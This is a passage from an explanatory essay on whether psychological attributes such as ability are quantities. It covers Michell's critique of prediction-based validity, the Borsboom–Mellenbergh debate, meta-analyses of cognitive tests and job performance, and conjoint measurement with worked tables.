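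The second coding correlates perfectly with the number of soldiers, yet military rank is not a quantity. So even a perfect correlation cannot establish additive structure on its own. The analyst could also choose the coding after seeing the criterion, and could have chosen a different coding for a different criterion. This is harmless in prediction as long as the coding keeps working for new officers, but it means the fit is not evidence about the attribute.

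### Prediction as a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio makes the third step of Michell's argument more exact. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true:

P(successful prediction | quantity) ÷ P(successful prediction | merely ordered or partly ordered)

We update the odds that the attribute is a quantity by multiplying them by this ratio. A ratio of 10 would be strong evidence for quantity, and a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. Suppose someone initially thinks reading ability is equally likely to be a quantity or merely ordered. She gives a correlation of 0.5 with exam marks a 60% probability if reading ability is a quantity and 55% if it is merely ordered. The ratio is then 60/55, or about 1.09, so a successful prediction should raise her confidence in quantity from 50% to about 52%.

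There are two reasons to think the ratio is close to 1. First, the quantity hypothesis predicts nothing about exam marks until a psychologist adds an assumption, such as that people with more of the ability tend to get higher marks. Someone who thinks the ability is only ordered can add the same assumption, with "a higher level" in place of "more". If the ability is only partly ordered, the assumption applies only to pairs of people who can be ranked, but the example of the three skills shows that there can be plenty of such pairs.

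Second, correlations depend almost entirely on order. Suppose reading scores and exam marks are jointly normal and correlate at 0.50. If we replace the reading scores with the students' ranks, the correlation is still 0.49. If we record only whether each student scored in the top or bottom half on the reading test, it is 0.40. So an attribute with only two levels could correlate with exam marks four-fifths as strongly as the full scores do.

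Since a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, Michell's argument doesn't count against the quantity hypothesis either. A psychologist with good independent reasons to think reading ability is a quantity could keep that view, though Michell thinks such reasons are lacking. He adds in the same article that performing an intellectual task always involves knowing something, and that knowing does not seem to be a quantitative relation. He also suggests that quantitative and non-quantitative processes might both contribute to differences in performance. Such a mixture could also predict exam marks.

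The length of a student's forearm is clearly a quantity, but it is probably useless for predicting exam marks. A failure to predict is therefore no evidence that an attribute lacks additive structure. Predictive success and failure are each about as likely when the attribute is a quantity as when it is not, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 in both cases. The same reasoning applies when a benchmark score predicts how well an AI model will do other work.

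### Validity as causation

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test results. They conclude that researchers should validate a test by studying how the attribute affects the scores, instead of how it relates to other attributes.

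A pregnancy test is valid because pregnancy exists and raises the level of a hormone that the test strip reacts to. The test would be just as valid if its results predicted nothing else of interest.

Good prediction cannot replace the causal condition. The count of three skills predicted success at 0.87, but there was no single "placement ability" whose variation caused the count to vary. Each skill caused its own part of the count. On the causal definition, the college would have valid tests of the three skills but not of placement ability.

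The definition also does not require the attribute to be a quantity. Pregnancy meets it, for example, even though it does not come in degrees. Borsboom and colleagues come close to saying this in a passage that Newton quotes in *The importance of ideas*: "there are no universal characteristics of measurement except the ontological claim involved". The ontological claim is that some attribute exists and helps to determine the results, which is far less than the traditional definition requires.

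Other accounts of validity give prediction more weight. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything it correlates with. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so a test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, traces the contrast to Samuel Messick, who saw validity as a property of the inferences people draw from a test, whereas Borsboom and colleagues see it as a property of the test itself.

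Employment law provides a practical case for these accounts. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that used intelligence tests to select people for better jobs, because a test has to assess people for the job and not in the abstract. Such an employer needs evidence that scores relate to the work. Proof that the test responds to a real attribute would help only if the attribute mattered for the job.

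William Revelle goes further in a talk on the Personality Project website and criticises the use of latent variables, which are unobserved variables that a statistical model infers from people's answers. He thinks they have led psychologists down a "beautifully seductive garden path", away from the problem of making tests useful.

Borsboom makes the opposite complaint in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (2006), arguing that the idea of criterion validity encourages psychologists to ask how strongly a test correlates with something else before they have asked how the test works. They then treat properties of the total score as properties of the attribute. For example, total scores order people along a single line by definition, so psychologists assume that the attribute does too, although distinct classes or several dimensions are often just as plausible.

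One of his examples is the Implicit Association Test, which is supposed to reveal unconscious preferences from how fast people sort faces and words. The 1998 article that introduced the test offered no model of how a preference would produce the response times. More than 420 papers had cited the article by the time a detailed modelling analysis, published eight years later, suggested that the scoring was quite problematic.

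Revelle and Borsboom are to some extent answering different questions. An employer choosing among applicants can follow Revelle, but a researcher who wants to know what implicit preference is, or whether it comes in amounts, has to start with Borsboom's question and then also test for additive structure.

### Equal prediction is not equal measurement

Psychologists have also used prediction to argue that a test works the same way for different groups. If a given score predicts the same outcome in each group, they conclude that the test is unbiased. The 1999 edition of the *Standards* described equal prediction as a broadly accepted definition of the absence of bias. Roger Millsap had shown two years earlier that the inference fails under realistic conditions, and Borsboom complains that this result barely changed practice.

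A numerical example shows why. Suppose that reading ability is a quantity, and that every score is a person's ability plus some random error. The average ability is 20 in one group and 30 in the other, and error accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores within each group. Two people, one from each group, both score 25. The person from the lower group is above that group's average, probably in part through good luck, so the best estimate of their ability is 24. The person from the higher group is below average, probably in part through bad luck, so the best estimate is 26. If exam marks depend on ability in the same way for everybody, the person from the higher group will on average get the higher mark.

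So a test that measures both groups in the same way makes unequal predictions from equal scores. If the predictions were equal, a measurement bias in the test would have to be offsetting the difference. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt made the well-known claim in 2000 that the issue of test bias was "scientifically dead". Their reason was that researchers hardly ever find unequal prediction. Borsboom concludes from Millsap's analysis that this finding is a reason to look for bias when the groups differ in average ability.

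This problem is separate from whether the attribute has additive structure, and stating it in the example required assuming that the attribute is a quantity. But it undermines the idea that prediction can replace measurement, because good and equal prediction in the example is a sign that the measurement is faulty.

### How well cognitive tests predict job performance

The best-known predictive claim in applied psychology is that scores on tests of general cognitive ability predict how well people do their jobs. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. The standard figure had been 0.51, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, until Sackett and other colleagues reanalysed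 the twentieth-century data in 2022 and lowered it to 0.31.

If test scores and job performance jointly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.22 means that 57% of the people in the top half on the test are also in the top half on the job, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With a correlation of 0.51, the figure is 67%.

Much of the disagreement is about the corrections. One adjusts for the unreliability of the criterion, which is often a supervisor's rating. The other adjusts for range restriction, which occurs because employers have performance records only for the people they hired. If they hired mostly high scorers, scores vary less among staff than among applicants, and the correlation among staff is lower than it would be among all applicants. The corrections nearly doubled the older figure, which was 0.28 before correction, but raised the newer one by less than half.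 The observed correlation is also lower in the newer data, so the dispute about corrections can't account for the whole drop.

Sackett et al. (2022) argued that earlier reviewers overestimated validity because they corrected for range restriction with unrepresentative data. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that this argument is essentially conceptual and needs empirical evidence. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*, trace some of the overestimation to researchers who compared the spread of employees' scores with national norms when they should have used the scores of recent local applicants. Applicants for a given job tend to be more alike than the general population, so national norms make range restriction look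 more severe than it is. This supports the view that some earlier corrections were too large, but not necessarily Sackett's exact figure.

How well a test predicts also depends on the criterion. Jeffrey Cucina and Theodore Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023), cite results from Project A, a large study of US Army personnel. After correction for range restriction, general mental ability correlated 0.15 with a factor drawn from supervisors' and peers' ratings, 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency and 0.63 with core technical proficiency. The two proficiency criteria combined ratings with tests of knowledge and hands-on tasks. The correlations may differ partly because a knowledge test resembles an ability test more than a supervisor's opinion does. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) continued the argument in *In defence of cognitive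 ability testing*, defending the use of the tests in hiring and admissions.

Whether the right figure is 0.22 or 0.51 matters a good deal to an employer, but it has no bearing on whether cognitive ability is a quantity. In Project A, the correlation was more than four times as high with one criterion as with another, although the structure of the soldiers' ability can't have changed between the two calculations.

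### From prediction to realism

Even a modest correlation seems to need an explanation, and realists about psychological attributes think the best one is that the attributes exist. In 1992, the personality psychologists Robert McCrae and Oliver John argued this way for the Big Five, a model that describes personality by five broad traits. They thought that if the traits were fictions, it would be hard to understand how they could explain what happens in people's lives.

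This is a reasonable argument for the existence of something. When reading scores predict exam marks year after year, chance is a poor explanation, and some real differences among students, or in their circumstances, probably affect both. But the argument doesn't establish how many such differences there are or what structure they have. In the hospital placement example, all three skills are real and cause both the score and the success, but a psychologist who inferred a single quantity of placement ability would be wrong. Inferring a quantity requires the further premise that additive structure is part of the best explanation. The correlation doesn't support that premise, because ordered classes or separate skills would explain it equally well.

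Good prediction does not even show that a score reflects a single cause. Psychologists and sociologists often combine income, education and occupation into an index of socioeconomic status. Such an index could predict a great deal, but it summarizes its components and does not cause them. Borsboom makes a similar criticism of the Big Five personality traits. Researchers commonly arrive at the traits by principal components analysis, a method that condenses many scores into a few weighted sums, and then describe the sums as biological tendencies with causal powers. When McCrae and colleagues tested in 1996 whether five underlying factors could reproduce the data, the model fitted poorly, and they concluded that the testing method had serious problems. They may have been right, but the traits' record in prediction could not show that the five factors exist, because weighted sums can predict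 without them.

In *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism*, Hood (2013) defends realism on different grounds, arguing from what psychometricians do rather than from their success in prediction. He lists three activities that presuppose a "minimal epistemic realism": choosing between models of the data, estimating ability with item response models, and making the individual the basic unit of analysis. He rejects Michell's charge of pathological science, finding in none of these activities the disregard for evidence that Michell objects to. In *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, Peterson disputes that choosing a model requires even this much realism.

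Hood's argument, like Lovie's, leaves the quantity hypothesis untested. Even if Hood is right about the three activities, and estimating somebody's ability does seem pointless unless that ability exists, the fact that an activity presupposes an ability is not evidence that the ability exists.

Hood's doctoral dissertation, *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics* (Hood, 2008), also shows that a realist about abilities can deny that a psychometric factor is a causal quantity. Hood argues that psychometric practice requires treating abilities as real, and that this commitment is harmless and productive. But he concludes that *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from the correlations among cognitive tests, is not an attribute that acts as a cause within individuals and makes sense only as a relation between them. On this view, a score on *g* could help an employer choose between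 two applicants without measuring an amount of anything that either of them has.

The dissertation also contains a case where the hidden attribute is certainly a quantity. In a town with no measuring sticks, somebody estimates adolescents' heights fairly accurately from their weights and shoe sizes. We know height is a quantity because people elsewhere have laid rods end to end. If nobody had ever done so, shoe sizes could still have predicted who could reach the top shelf, but that success would not have shown that height is additive.

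Successful prediction would be evidence for additive structure if the quantity hypothesis led to a forecast that its rivals did not. Suppose coding officers' ranks as 1, 2, 4, 8 fitted the number of soldiers they command, and an analyst then fixed this spacing in advance and found that it also fitted a series of unrelated criteria better than any other. If the attribute were merely ordered, there would be no reason to expect the same spacing to keep fitting best, although a hidden link among the criteria might produce that result. Temperature came to be accepted as a quantity partly because of similar regularities. The usual validity correlation does not test for additive structure in this way, because it is nearly the same whichever spacing the analyst uses.

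## What a crucial test of quantity must do

A crucial test of the quantity hypothesis should give different results depending on whether the attribute is a quantity or merely ordinal. Michell set this condition in 2000, which a correlation with exam marks does not meet.

Michell adds conditions in other papers, though he says in 2008 that he is not listing them all. Researchers need a theory of the attribute from which they can work out which questions to use and what additive structure would mean for those questions. They must not throw out questions because the answers fit badly. They must also be as willing to give up the quantity hypothesis as any other assumption behind the test.

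### Results that depend on more than order

A prediction can be risky and still have nothing to do with quantity. As Michell noted in 1997, Spearman tested only how many abilities his data required, yet his theory led to a precise prediction about any four tests. If one ability accounts for all the correlations among them, then multiplying the correlation between tests 1 and 2 by the one between tests 3 and 4 should give the same result as multiplying the correlation between tests 1 and 3 by the one between tests 2 and 4.

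Spearman's forecast can hold even when the attribute behind the scores is not a quantity. Suppose half the pupils in a school have had lessons in a subject and half have not, and nothing else connects their scores on four tests. Having had lessons is a yes-or-no attribute with no additive structure. Suppose it correlates at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with scores on tests 1 to 4. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their correlations with having had lessons, so tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, tests 3 and 4 at 0.30, tests 1 and 3 at 0.48, and tests 2 and 4 at 0.35. The product of the first two correlations is 0.168, and so is the product of the last two, as Spearman's theory requires.

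The loudness gaps in Fechner's case make a better test, because additive structure requires the combined gaps to match and a real listener might find that they don't. If the sensation is merely ordered, the combined gaps need not differ and could match by luck. A mismatch therefore counts against quantity, but a match supports it only to the extent that a merely ordered sensation would have been likely to produce a mismatch. If a quantity would always produce a match and a merely ordered sensation would do so half the time, a single match doubles the odds that the sensation is a quantity. Ten matches in ten independent trials would multiply the odds by about 1,000.

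### Comparisons that order leaves open

Michell (2008) divided pairs of ratios into those that the order of the levels settles and those that it leaves open, which helps researchers find results of this kind. If an attribute has levels 8, 6, 3 and 2, raising the highest level to 12 leaves their order unchanged.

| Ratios compared | Highest level is 8 | Highest level is 12 | Does order settle the result? |
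|---|---|---|---|
| Highest to lowest, second to third | 8/2 = 4 is greater than 6/3 = 2 | 12/2 = 6 is greater than 6/3 = 2 | Yes |
| Highest to third, second to lowest | 8/3 = 2.67 is less than 6/2 = 3 | 12/3 = 4 is greater than 6/2 = 3 | No |

Only comparisons like the one in the bottom row, where one ratio has both the larger numerator and the larger denominator, are diagnostic, meaning they can help distinguish a quantity from an attribute that is merely ordered.

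Michell applies this to test questions through the simplest item response model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. In one version of the model, the odds of a right answer equal the person's ability divided by the question's difficulty. Someone with ability 8 has an 80% chance on a question of difficulty 2, and someone with ability 6 has a 67% chance on a question of difficulty 3. Anyone who thinks that ability helps and difficulty hinders would expect the more able person to do better here. But if the two people swap questions, the more able person has a 73% chance and the other a 75% chance. If the more able person's ability were 12 instead of 8, their chance would be 80%, and they would do better than the other person. So the informative cases are those in which a more able person attempts a harder question and a less able person an easier one.

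A single diagnostic comparison cannot show whether ability is a quantity, because ability could be a quantity whichever person does better. But additive structure rules out certain combinations of results, and the cancellation conditions of conjoint measurement specify which ones.

A model can also score well overall while doing no better than chance on the diagnostic comparisons. Suppose a researcher sorts people into five ability groups and gives every group the same four questions, which differ in difficulty. This gives 20 success rates and 190 pairs to compare. Order settles 130 of these comparisons: 70 involve the same group or the same question, and in another 60 the abler group has the easier question. Only the remaining 60, in which the abler group has the harder question, are diagnostic. Someone who knew the order of the groups and the questions, and tossed a coin for the diagnostic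 pairs, would on average get 160 of the 190 right, or 84%. A researcher who claims to have found a quantity should therefore report the diagnostic comparisons separately.

### A theory of what the questions demand

Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, argues that an experimenter's theory of the attribute must be detailed enough to specify the situations in which a prediction should hold. In psychological testing, those situations include the test questions, so he thinks the choice of questions should follow from the theory. He says psychometricians usually write the questions by informal methods instead.

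In his 2008 article, Michell says the theory should also explain what it would mean for one question to require exactly two or three times as much ability as another. Psychologists have theories of why one question is harder than another, such as Jean Piaget's account of how children's thinking develops, but Michell knows of none that explains how much more ability the harder question requires. He quotes the psychometrician Susan Embretson, who wrote in 2006 that for attributes of this kind "there is no natural metric".

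An imaginary theory of mental arithmetic shows what is missing. On this theory, questions are hard because they take up working memory, the mental store that holds information during a task. Every number a person has to keep in mind takes up the same amount of the store, and every rule takes up as much as two numbers. A question with four numbers and one rule takes up as much as six numbers, and a question with two numbers and five rules takes up as much as twelve, so "twice as demanding" has a definite meaning. The theory also allows a crucial test. Once researchers have found that replacing one rule with two numbers leaves a question equally hard, they can replace two rules with four numbers. If demands on the store add up, the new question should be as hard as the old one. If questions are merely ordered by difficulty, it could be easier or harder.

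Michell regards a test without such a theory as second best, even if it concentrates on diagnostic comparisons. This is probably too strict as a general rule, since people discovered that lengths add by laying rods end to end, without a theory of what length consists of. But a surveyor who lays down two rods has little choice about what counts as their combined length, whereas a psychologist can write a question in many ways. Without a theory that fixes the choice of questions in advance, it is hard to tell whether a success reflects the attribute or the questions selected, and easy to blame a failure on the wording.

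### Questions that fit badly

Test developers typically begin with a large pool of questions and drop those that do not fit their model. Michell (2004, 2008) objects that this builds a test with certain properties but does not test a hypothesis about the attribute. He says that with enough effort, a developer could find questions to fit any model, even the very demanding one that the sociologist Louis Guttman proposed in 1944, in which anyone who answers a question correctly also answers every easier one correctly.

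The answers of Ana, Ben and Chloe show how this can happen. Chloe, who got questions 11 to 36 right, could not be ranked against Ana (1 to 20) or Ben (1 to 25). Suppose the developer judges questions 1 to 10 faulty and drops them. Ana is left with questions 11 to 20, Ben with 11 to 25 and Chloe with 11 to 36. Ben now has all of Ana's correct answers and more, and Chloe has all of Ben's and more, so the answers form a perfect order even though nothing about the three readers has changed.

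A college that only wants to rank its applicants consistently can reasonably drop questions that don't fit. Researchers can also reasonably drop a question that has a misprint or breaks a rule they set before seeing any answers. But to test whether an attribute is a quantity, a developer who has dropped questions because of misfit needs to start again with new ones. Giving the surviving questions to new people is not enough, because the developer chose those questions for the order they produced, and they may well produce it again. If the theory explains what makes questions hard, new questions written by the same rules should fit as well as the old ones.

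### Can anyone test the quantity hypothesis on its own?

A researcher who follows all this advice still needs many assumptions besides quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, base their main objection to Michell on this. They accept that item response models do not test the quantity hypothesis directly. A typical model also assumes that answers depend on only one attribute and that the chance of success rises with it along a particular curve, and the questions must be well worded and free of cultural bias. If the model fails, any of these assumptions could be at fault.

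Borsboom and Mellenbergh see this as an instance of the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. They argue that if this makes psychometrics pathological, then all of science is pathological. They add that psychometricians regularly reject item response models that don't fit, so the quantity hypothesis is tested, together with the model's other assumptions.

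Michell replies that they have misread Duhem. Scientists always need other propositions to derive a prediction, but what they learn when the prediction fails depends on what they already accept. If they are sure of everything else, they can reject the one hypothesis in doubt. In Duhem's words, "the validity of his conclusion is as great as the validity of his confidence".

A failed test is stronger evidence that an attribute is not a quantity when the researcher is more confident in the test's other assumptions. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that demands on working memory are quantitative or not. Her test will fail if they are not, or if either of two unrelated assumptions is false. A failure should raise her confidence that the demands are not quantitative from 50% to 91% if she is 95% sure of each assumption, but only to 57% if she is 50% sure of each.

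So Michell is right that the Duhem–Quine thesis does not make a test of quantity impossible. But researchers still need good evidence for the other assumptions, and in psychology this evidence is often thin. For instance, if the question with four extra numbers turned out too easy, this might be because people grouped the numbers, remembering 1, 9, 8 and 4 as a year. If the researchers thought of this explanation, they could rule it out by using numbers without a familiar pattern.

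Michell ran into the same difficulty with data that L. L. Thurstone collected in the 1920s on people's judgments of how serious various crimes were. *Scientific Measurement*, a piece from a website about Rasch's model, quotes him as concluding that either the seriousness of crimes is not a quantity or some other part of Thurstone's theory of how people compare things is false. Borsboom and Mellenbergh would expect this kind of result.

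They also object, more specifically, that a question might lead some of the most intelligent people to a more complicated answer than the one the tester had in mind. It might then be harder than another question for very intelligent people and easier for everyone else. The cancellation conditions could fail for these questions even if intelligence is a quantity, because the conditions follow only if ability and difficulty combine additively in producing the answers. Michell's brief reply does not discuss this example. Researchers can partly guard against the problem by checking whether the same question is the harder of the two for abler and less able people, which requires only an order. However, success on two questions can rise with ability at different rates without the order of their difficulty ever changing, and this check would miss such cases.

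Borsboom and Mellenbergh are less convincing when they cite the frequent rejection of models. A model's failure counts against the quantity hypothesis only if researchers are willing to consider that the hypothesis might be false. Michell looked at six textbooks on test theory, published between 1968 and 2001, to see how their authors explain misfit. They consider, for example, whether the test involves more than one ability or whether some questions separate strong and weak candidates more sharply than others, but none of them suggests that the ability might not be a quantity. Textbooks are an imperfect guide to what researchers do, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh do mention a premature assumption of quantity among the possible causes of misfit. Still, if researchers revise every other assumption until the model fits, they have not tested the quantity hypothesis.

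### When a good fit is persuasive

Michell's 2008 article cites the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler, who argued in 2000 that the persuasiveness of a good fit depends on which results the theory could not have fitted and how likely those results were. A theory that could have fitted almost any result gains little support from fitting the one that occurred.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a good fit supports the claim that an attribute is a quantity. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of fitting if the attribute is a quantity. If it has a 90% chance of fitting when the attribute is merely ordered, a good fit should raise someone's confidence in quantity from 50% to only 51%. If it has a 10% chance of fitting when the attribute is merely ordered, the same fit should raise their confidence to 90%. Dropping questions that fit badly greatly weakens the evidence because it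 pushes the chance of fitting a merely ordered attribute towards 100%.

Some experiments suggest that the second figure can easily be high. In 1994 Michell wrote a set of attitude statements with a deliberate order in their meanings. People's responses almost perfectly fitted a strict item response model, Clyde Coombs's unfolding theory, in which people endorse the statements closest to their own position. Two later studies had the same result. These studies show that a researcher can get an excellent fit by putting nothing but order into the statements, though they do not show that attitudes lack additive structure.

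Researchers can estimate the second figure for their own study by simulation. They generate answers from an attribute that is only ordered, process them in the same way as the real answers, including any step that discards questions, and count how often the model fits. An attribute can be ordered but not quantitative in many ways, so they should simulate several. If the model fits most of the simulated sets of answers, its fit to the real answers is only weak evidence that the attribute is a quantity.

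A good fit is also weak evidence if the sample was too small to reveal a clear failure. The piece on Thurstone's crimes criticizes Michell for demanding statistically significant differences everywhere, even between crimes that people consider equally serious. It proposes instead that measurement exists unless the data clearly fail some criterion. The criticism is fair, because two crimes can be equally serious just as two rods can be equally long. But the proposed rule would reward researchers for collecting too little data. Suppose two groups should have equal success rates if an attribute is a quantity, but their true rates are 70% and 60%. With 20 people in each group, a standard significance test would detect the difference only about one time in ten. With 1,000 in each group, it would almost always do so.

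### A checklist for published claims

A reader can put these questions to any study that claims to have measured a psychological attribute:

1. **Does the conclusion need a quantity?** If it would survive any rescaling that keeps the scores in order, the other questions don't matter.
2. **What result would have counted against quantity but not against mere order?** If there is none, the study did not test the quantity hypothesis, however well the model fitted.
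3. **How did the diagnostic comparisons come out?** These pit an abler person on a harder question against a less able person on an easier one. An overall fit figure can hide poor results here.
4. **Where did the questions come from?** Look for rules that another researcher could use to write new questions and predict their difficulty before anyone answers them.
5. **What would make one question twice as demanding as another?** An answer such as "twice the score on our scale" only restates the numbers.
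6. **How many questions did the researchers start with, and how many did they keep?** If they dropped some for misfit, look for a repeat of the study with new questions.
7. **What else had to be true for the test to work?** Each assumption needs support that doesn't come from the fit of the same model.
8. **What did the researchers change when the model failed?** If they revised everything except the assumption of quantity, the eventual fit is no evidence for it.
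9. **How often would a merely ordered attribute have passed?** Look for a simulation, and for a sample large enough to reveal a failure.

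## Testing for quantity with conjoint measurement

Conjoint measurement uses the order of the joint effects of two factors. It gives psychologists a way to find evidence that an attribute is not a quantity, even if it is ordered. A researcher can use the theory without knowing in advance that either factor, or the outcome, is a quantity. Luce and Tukey's 1964 paper on the theory was the first article in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*. The economist Gérard Debreu had independently reached a closely related result in 1960.

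### Two factors and an ordered outcome

Michell illustrates the theory with ability and motivation, both of which affect how well someone performs an intellectual task. Suppose a psychologist can sort people into three levels of ability and three levels of motivation. That gives nine combinations, which she can rank from the worst performance to the best, but she has no numbers other than these ranks.

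She first checks independence (single cancellation). If people of high ability outperform people of medium ability when motivation is low, they must also do so when it is medium or high. Likewise, the order of the motivation levels must be the same at each level of ability. When independence holds, each factor has an order that does not depend on the other, but an attribute that is merely ordered can also meet this condition.

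Independence leaves open how ability trades off against motivation. It does not determine whether an able but lazy person will outperform a keen but less able one, and additive structure restricts how such comparisons can come out. Suppose performance rises with the sum of an ability value (a₁, a₂ or a₃, from low to high) and a motivation value (m₁, m₂ or m₃), and the psychologist observes two things:

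- Medium ability with low motivation beats low ability with medium motivation, so a₂ + m₁ > a₁ + m₂.
- High ability with medium motivation beats medium ability with high motivation, so a₃ + m₂ > a₂ + m₃.

Adding the left sides and the right sides gives a₂ + m₁ + a₃ + m₂ > a₁ + m₂ + a₂ + m₃. The a₂ and m₂ on each side cancel, leaving a₃ + m₁ > a₁ + m₃. High ability with low motivation must therefore rank above low ability with high motivation, a requirement called double cancellation.

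The first observation means that going from low to medium ability is worth more than going from low to medium motivation. The second means that the same is true of going from medium to high. If these steps add up, going from low to high ability must be worth more than going from low to high motivation, as the condition requires, but this need not hold if the levels are merely ordered.

### Two tables that differ in two cells

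In this table, 1 is the worst performance and 9 the best:

| | Low motivation | Medium motivation | High motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Medium ability | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| High ability | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column from top to bottom, so independence holds. Given that 3 exceeds 2 and 8 exceeds 7, double cancellation requires 6 to exceed 4, which it does. Adding ability values of 0, 3 and 6 to motivation values of 0, 2 and 4 reproduces the whole ranking. The sums are 0, 2 and 4 in the top row, 3, 5 and 7 in the middle row, and 6, 8 and 10 in the bottom row.

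Now exchange the 4 and the 6:

| | Low motivation | Medium motivation | High motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium ability | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| High ability | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks still rise along every row and column. Again 3 exceeds 2 and 8 exceeds 7, but 4 does not exceed 6. Each step in ability is worth more than the matching step in motivation, yet the two steps in ability together are worth less than the two in motivation. No values for the rows and columns can produce this ranking by addition.

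The two sets of ranks correlate at 0.93, so a check on prediction could easily miss the difference. Fitting an additive formula to the ranks wouldn't reveal it clearly either, because the best such formula accounts for 99% of the variance in the first table and 94% in the second, and most researchers would consider 94% a very good fit.

### From a ranking to a scale

Luce and Tukey need two further conditions to get from an ordered table to a scale. One is solvability, which requires that a change in one factor can always exactly offset a change in the other. For example, if one person is more able than another, there must be some level of motivation at which the less able person performs just as well.

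Solvability lets the psychologist mark off equal steps in ability. She starts with someone of low ability and medium motivation, and finds the ability that gives the same performance with low motivation. The difference between the two abilities exactly offsets the step from low to medium motivation. Next she takes someone with the new ability and medium motivation, finds the still higher ability that gives the same performance with low motivation, and so on. Measurement theorists call the resulting series of abilities a standard sequence. The Archimedean condition requires that enough of these steps will pass any level of ability, so that no level is infinitely far above another.

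If the outcome is ordered and all four conditions hold (independence, double cancellation, solvability and the Archimedean condition), the theorem guarantees a number f(a) for every level of ability and a number g(m) for every level of motivation such that:

(a, m) is at least as good as (b, n) exactly when f(a) + g(m) ≥ f(b) + g(n).

Any other numbers that work can be obtained by multiplying f and g by the same positive constant and adding a constant to each. Both factors are therefore measured on interval scales with a common unit, so the psychologist could say how large a difference in motivation offsets a given difference in ability.

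A small table that passes establishes much less than this. In the first table above, ability values of 0, 3 and 5.5 reproduce the ranking just as well as 0, 3 and 6 or 0, 3 and 6.5. The table therefore doesn't determine whether the upper step in ability is smaller than, equal to or larger than the lower one, as an interval scale would. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement*, a mathematical study of tables with finitely many levels, treats whether a solution is unique separately from whether one exists.

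Even with a perfect scale, we could not tell whether the factors add or multiply. If we raise 2 to the power of each value in the first table, the ability values become 1, 8 and 64, and the motivation values become 1, 4 and 16. Multiplying these new values gives the same ranking as adding the original ones. Someone who believes that performance is ability times motivation can therefore use the same test.

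This ambiguity affects the sort of scale Stevens wanted for loudness. Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, asked whether people who judge "ratios" of sensations do something different from people who judge "differences". If they did, the two sets of judgments should rank some pairs of stimuli differently. For example, 4/1 is greater than 7/3, but 4 − 1 is less than 7 − 3. An experiment can reveal this only if both members of the pair vary, because dividing by a fixed standard and subtracting it leave the stimuli in the same order. Birnbaum reanalysed nine experiments of this kind and found strong evidence that people use a single operation, probably subtraction, under both instructions. So a listener who calls one tone "twice as loud" as another may be reporting a difference.

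### How much a pass is worth

An attribute that is merely ordered can easily pass the double cancellation test in a small table. There are 42 ways to put the ranks 1 to 9 in a three-by-three table so that every row and column rises. Only six of them violate double cancellation, and the other 36 have additive solutions. If a merely ordered attribute were equally likely to produce any of the 42, it would pass 86% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that the attribute is a quantity should then be only 54% confident after it passes.

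A researcher can make this look much more impressive by pointing out that nine results in a completely random order would pass both conditions only once in 280 times. But they would pass independence alone only once in 240 times, so nearly all of the apparent severity comes from independence, which is a condition about order.

Counting tests can mislead in the same way. A three-by-three table contains 36 instances of double cancellation, one for each way of assigning its rows and columns to the roles in the condition. Michell showed in 1988 that 30 of them hold automatically if independence holds, and that the other six either all hold or all fail. The table therefore contains only one test that bears on quantity. A four-by-four table contains 16 such tests, and a five-by-five table contains 100.

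Michell also cleared up a confusion about tables in which the two starting comparisons point in opposite directions. Suppose the lower step favours ability and the upper step favours motivation. The whole climb could then favour either one without a violation, and earlier researchers recorded such cases as "no test". But if the whole climb favours ability and the upper step favours motivation, the lower step must favour ability, which it does. Some pair of comparisons always implies the third, so every case is either a pass or a violation.

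Larger tables are less likely to meet the conditions by chance. James Arbuckle and James Larimer in 1976, and Gary McClelland in 1977, counted the tables that meet the conditions, and later researchers extended the counts. A table is very unlikely to pass by chance once at least one factor has more than three levels.

A ranking of a table with four levels of each factor can pass every test of double cancellation and still have no additive solution. In 1964 Dana Scott described a hierarchy of further conditions, each adding up more inequalities than the last. Triple cancellation, for instance, adds up three. Michell notes that data from a finite table can never test solvability or the Archimedean condition directly, but that Scott's conditions can take their place. He also notes that any finite table has only finitely many of these conditions to check.

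Many of the cancellation conditions give no information about quantity. Ben Richards found that some instances of triple cancellation contradict independence, and that many others hold automatically once double cancellation does. Michell complained in 2008 that nobody had worked out which tests beyond triple cancellation were informative. A researcher with error-free rankings can avoid this problem by checking independence first and then having a computer search for row and column values that satisfy every comparison at once. If independence holds but no such values exist, the factors do not combine additively.

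### Telling violations from noise

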